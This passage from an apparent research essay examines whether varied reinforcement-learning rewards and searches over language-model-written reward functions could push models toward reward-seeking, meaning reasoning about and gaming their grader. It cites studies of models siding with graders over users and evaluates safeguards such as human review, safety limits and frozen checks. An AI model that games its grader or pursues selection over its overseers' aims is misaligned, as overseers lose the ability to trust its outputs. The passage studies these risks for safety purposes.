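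If the 20 updates are spread over ten environments that each reward a different habit, each habit doubles only twice and ends at 0.004. Reasoning about the grader is rewarded in all ten, so it still doubles 20 times and accounts for about half of the model's behaviour. *Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind and finds that enough variety among environments can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

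The calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader works in every environment from the start. It also leaves out useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, which varied rewards also strengthen for the same reason. Varied rewards could therefore make a model both more capable and more inclined to seek reward, and the argument doesn't show which effect is larger.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test on four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and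 found no such effect. Neither test varied only the number of reward functions, so neither shows whether their variety was responsible for the results.

This concern hardly applies to most of the searches described so far, because they train each policy from scratch on a single reward function, and a small network that controls a robot has no concept of a grader. It applies more to a language model that serves as the solver for thousands of generated tasks.

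Some newer methods, including RDA and both of the new BIRD methods, also use warm starts, in which each candidate's policy starts from the best policy found so far. The outer loop then selects policies as well as reward functions, so a trait that raises the fitness can persist even if no generated reward function rewards it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that models may come to pursue whatever gets them selected, a broader aim than reward in the current episode. In a system with warm starts and an intrinsic score, such a policy would pursue empowerment or coverage directly.

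Developers may be able to check for this before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that how common a behaviour is at the start and how much of an advantage it has under the reward function together help predict how reinforcement learning will change it. A related formula, fitted on one run, predicted gains in the different parts of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A developer could sample a model's answers to generated tasks, find those that reason about the grader, and see whether they receive higher rewards than the rest. The report does not test this use. The check would also miss any behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, and in the calculation above reward-seeking started at one in a million.

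### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Human review has the most direct evidence behind it. In the BIRD study, it exposed the flailing humanoids, inaccurate task descriptions, and camera angles that hid the outcome. It works less well when video doesn't show the harm, so reviewers of a scratching robot would need force readings as well as clips. Reviewing only the ratings that people feel unsure about would not be enough, because low-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.27 on average and medium-confidence ones by 0.32, although the sample was too small to show a reliable difference between the two. Reviewers would also have no task description to guide them when judging a policy selected by an intrinsic score.

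An outer loop could enforce safety limits separately from the score by discarding every policy that ever presses too hard, however well it scores. Limits for contact between robots and people have already been published. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, uses a weaker safeguard. It prompts the language model to write rewards for stable, smooth motion, but the outer loop can still select a reward program that fails to produce such motion.

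Such a limit covers only harms that the designer has thought of, and rare violations are easy to miss. If a policy exceeds the limit in one episode out of 100, a three-episode test has a 97% chance of missing it, and a 100-episode test has a 37% chance. None of the studies of language-model reward designers tested such a limit in the outer loop.

The closest test comes from office work. In *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a set of checks for each task, then stress-tests them with examples that should pass, examples that should fail and near misses. Repairs to the checks must not undo any earlier correct judgement. The system then freezes the checks and accepts a revised piece of work only if it ranks higher than the agent's plain attempt and fails no check that the plain attempt passed. The share of tasks that agents completed in all three runs rose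 from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another.

These results are for the whole system, which also uses many more model calls than a plain attempt. Other language models label the examples, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are. They also did not use the checks in reinforcement learning. The method would be hard to apply to an intrinsic score, because labeling the keypad policy as an example that should fail requires already knowing that the keypad is worthless.

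In BIRD, a simpler test before training checked whether a reward function scored an expert policy higher than a random one. The test was useless, rejecting none of about 600 candidates. Language models rarely write rewards bad enough to fail such a test, and a reward that passes may still score other behaviour above the expert's.

Testing the winner in unseen environments has a mixed record. Metoyer's searched reward passed an ordinary transfer test but failed when a reset button appeared. Retraining the winner from new random starting points, as Jaswal and colleagues did ten times for each winner, corrects for luck in the search but doesn't reveal new shortcuts.

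Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in language models, and ranked the methods by public safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Strong selection on a proxy can therefore find methods that transfer. But each of those benchmarks measured a known fault, which an intrinsic score does not.

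Combining scores helps only if they fail in different cases. The keypad scores 10 bits on both coverage and empowerment, so an outer loop that took the lower of the two would still choose it over the room, which scores 4 bits on both. Adding information gain would remove the keypad's advantage once the robot had learned the keypad, but the room would also score zero by then. A measure of naturalness or harm would add more than another intrinsic score, and the BIRD researchers recommend including naturalness in the objective. They did not try this, and the disagreement between their two raters suggests that naturalness would be hard to measure.

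Limiting the search sacrifices little performance. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns in BIRD, and a method that used about a tenth as much training did worse, but by less than the researchers expected. If one reward function in 1,000 were degenerate and outscored all the others, a search that sampled 40 at random would select a degenerate one 4% of the time, and a search that sampled 400 would do so 33% of the time. A smaller search does not help when the fault is common, as on HumanoidBench, where every policy that scored above 75% looked unnatural. The human study did not compare policies from early and late rounds, so it can't show whether stopping sooner would have produced more natural behaviour.
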